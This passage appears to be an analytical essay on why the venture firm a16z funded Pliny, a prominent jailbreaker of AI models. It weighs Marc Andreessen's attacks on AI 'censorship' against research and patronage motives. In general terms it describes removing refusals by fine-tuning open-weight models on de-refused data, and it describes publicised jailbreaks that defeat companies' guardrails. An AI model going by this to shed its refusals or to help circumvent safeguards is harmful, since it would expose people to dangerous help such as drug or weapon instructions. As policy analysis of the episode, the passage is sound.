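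In August 2025 a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in initial commitments. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates.) It favours national AI rules over separate state ones. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring safety plans from large AI developers. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was another founding backer. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and has been one of Pliny's main targets, so a16z's alliance with Brockman in its largest political effort on AI makes sense only if the campaign is about laws rather than the limits companies put on their own models.

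By 2026 the firm was also presenting open source as a matter of national competition. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argued that start-ups and researchers around the world will probably build on open-source tools because these are cheap and easy to modify. They want those tools to be American. Users who can modify an open-weight model can also train out its refusals.

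The export control on Fable 5 that June was a much more drastic restriction than SB 1047, and Andreessen's general argument counts against it. But he had supported Donald Trump, whose administration imposed it, so Andreessen's older essays are a poor guide to how he or his partners saw the control.

### Andreessen on refusals

Andreessen has also attacked the limits that companies build into their own models, mostly as political censorship. In his 2023 essay for a16z, he compared efforts to align AI with "human values" to the fights over moderating social media. He conceded that every platform will restrict some content, because every country bans some and nearly everyone rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. But he thought that once a company builds a system to block terrible content, governments and activists will inevitably push it to block more. He thought the stakes were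 higher for AI than for social media because AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, pointed out that Andreessen's essay gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. Jacobs objected that the people worried about AI killing everyone are mostly not the people who want speech codes. Jacobs's objection matters here because the essay does not distinguish between two kinds of refusal. A chatbot may decline to write a joke because its developer finds it offensive, or decline to explain nerve agents because the answer could help someone kill people. Andreessen's complaints are nearly all about the first kind.

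In October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which was harsher. According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, the manifesto treats impeding AI development in any way as killing the people AI would have saved. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the manifesto's list of bad ideas, which includes "existential risk", "risk management" and "trust and safety". Technology companies usually call the departments that enforce their content rules "trust and safety", so the list covers companies' own rules as well as regulation.

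By December 2024, Andreessen was citing Google's Gemini as an example of AI censorship. It had produced pictures of a black George Washington earlier that year, and he told the journalist Bari Weiss that such results were "100% intentional". UnHerd (2024) quotes him as saying that AI companies were "born as censorship machines" and that large groups of employees write the policies and encode them into the systems. He called political control of AI at least a thousand times more dangerous than political control of social media. He hoped the culture would change, and said that censored AI would arrive by default "unless people fight it".

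That remark is probably the best evidence that he might pay someone to break guardrails. However, Gemini produced the Washington picture rather than refusing the request, and Andreessen objected to the result. Pliny's collection of extracted system prompts is more relevant to this complaint than the jailbreaks are, because it lets outsiders read some of the instructions that companies write for their models.

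In an early 2025 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen distinguished more clearly between restrictions set by companies and those set by governments. He listed censorship among the industry's "trillion-dollar" questions, asking what companies train their models to discuss and how often the models give moral lectures. He doubted that many countries would want to run their schools and hospitals on an AI trained in left-wing Californian politics. This question was partly commercial, since a model that lectures its users may lose customers abroad. He also accused the Biden administration of planning to control AI as he said it had controlled social media and banks, and the European Union of trying to lock in a harsh censorship regime. He thought the 2024 election had largely removed the danger in America.

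None of this amounts to saying that a chatbot should explain how to make methamphetamine, which is the sort of thing Pliny asks for. Andreessen and Pliny agree on a good deal. Both talk about a slippery slope, and both would rather deal with harm outside the model. Andreessen favors criminal law and defensive technology, while Pliny favors measures such as controls on drug ingredients. But Pliny thinks guardrails in general are nearly useless, and Andreessen accepts that some restrictions are unavoidable.

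### The case for a political motive

The grant programme funded work against refusals from the beginning. Bornstein and Radovanovic called the removal of censorship useful in their August 2023 launch post, and The Decoder's *Open source AI projects get a much-needed boost with new grant program* reported that the first batch included "uncensored LLM fine-tuning".

To produce an uncensored model, a developer typically fine-tunes (further trains) an open-weight model on examples from which the refusals have been removed. Everyone who downloads the result has a model that rarely refuses, whereas a jailbreak works on one conversation at a time and the company can try to block it. So a16z had already backed a more thorough way of removing refusals nearly two years before it named Pliny. Its leaders' stated views and its earlier grants are both consistent with opposition to AI restrictions, and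 someone who publishes methods for defeating every major company's guardrails was an obvious next choice.

a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* argues that "consumer safety" groups take money from large philanthropic networks and from established companies that benefit from less competition, and use fear to shape legislation. Andreessen's 2023 essay suggests that anyone who receives grants to foster AI panic is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, people may also fairly ask what a firm with large AI investments gains by funding a critic of guardrails. Jacobs made the same point about Andreessen, who gets richer as AI succeeds. But a financial interest doesn't show that a view is insincere, and Pliny had called guardrails fruitless more than a year before a16z announced the grant.

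The main problem with the political explanation is that a16z did little to publicize the grant, and a political statement has to reach an audience. In their announcement, Radovanovic and Bornstein named Pliny only in a sentence about experimental work and in the list of recipients, and they never mentioned censorship, safety or regulation. It would have been an ideal time for a statement against AI laws, because Congress was considering a ban on enforcing the states' AI laws. The Senate dropped the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, five days after the announcement.

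It's also unclear which side Pliny's work helps. An opponent of SB 1047 could argue that jailbreaks show it's unfair to hold developers responsible for misuse, since nobody knows how to build a model that can't be tricked. A supporter could reply that companies should be regulated because they're selling powerful systems they can't control. In the Fable episode, a jailbreak did lead to a government restriction. a16z couldn't have known in 2025 that this would happen, but the supporter's argument was already available then.

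### The case for research and for patronage

a16z's own explanation is that it was supporting independent research. Radovanovic and Bornstein wrote that the 2025 batch was about understanding the capabilities of the most advanced models and "testing their boundaries". They wanted to move beyond saturated benchmarks, meaning tests on which the best models all score so highly that the results no longer separate them. Pliny fits this purpose better than one might expect. A model that refuses a question reveals little about whether it knows the answer, so a tester who wants to measure the underlying ability may have to get past the refusal first. SWE-Bench and ARC Prize measure what models can do on fixed sets of problems, while Pliny looks for abilities that nobody thought to put in a test.

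The earlier batches support this explanation only in part. According to Bornstein and Radovanovic, the second batch went to Common Crawl, Axolotl, SkyPilot, LMSys, LLaVA, Deforum and Lucidrains. Common Crawl collects web pages that developers use as training data, LLaVA is a model that can interpret images, and most of the rest make software for building or running models. Two members of LMSys, Lianmin Zheng and Ying Sheng, received another grant in 2025 for SGLang. The programme therefore has a record of funding useful technical work and giving further grants to people who do it well. Pliny's output is much less like conventional research. A prompt that works shows that a weakness exists, but a researcher would normally also measure how often it works and try to explain why.

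The remaining possibility is that a16z enjoys paying for strange things on the internet. Andreessen had already sent bitcoin to Truth Terminal, and in *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) told the story with obvious delight and called the bot's posts "often hilarious". Ayrey, Janus and Pliny were then all in the 2025 batch. All three had made their names through odd conversations with chatbots, so their inclusion in a list of infrastructure projects must have been deliberate. Five of the eight entries were conventional, though, so amusement can't explain the whole batch. The interest in Truth Terminal wasn't entirely idle either, since a16z is a major investor in crypto and an anonymous developer had created a token linked to the bot. The token had reached a valuation of $300 million by the time Horowitz and Andreessen discussed it.

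The size of the grant would help to separate these explanations, but a16z hasn't published it. For scale, another funder, AI Grant, offers open-source projects $5,000 to $50,000 with "no strings attached". If Pliny received $50,000, that would be 0.05% of the $100 million first committed to the super PAC Leading the Future. a16z was only one of the super PAC's backers, but even if it contributed just $10 million, the grant would equal 0.5% of its contribution. A grant of that size could still have had a political motive, but it would suggest a minor decision, which the staff running the programme could have made without thinking much about policy.

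a16z also owned stakes in companies whose models Pliny attacks. It had invested in OpenAI, led a funding round for the French developer Mistral in December 2023, and joined one for Elon Musk's xAI in May 2024. If a16z had thought that jailbreaks seriously damaged these businesses, it would have been paying someone to reduce the value of its own shares. More likely it regarded them as harmless or mildly useful, since a public jailbreak also gives a developer something to fix. One could still find a commercial motive, because Musk marketed xAI's chatbot as less censored than its rivals and would gain if users came to resent strict guardrails. But xAI was one investment among many, and OpenAI's stricter models were another.

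The most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of research and patronage. Pliny was entertaining and already well known among people who follow AI on X, and his work fit the theme of the batch. The firm's politics probably mattered more passively. A funder who believed that AI refusals protect the public would have hesitated to reward someone for publishing ways to get around them, but a16z did not have that concern.

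AI safety researchers don't appear to have published any criticism of the grant. This is weak evidence of what they think of it, because the announcement attracted little attention and some of them may never have heard of the grant.
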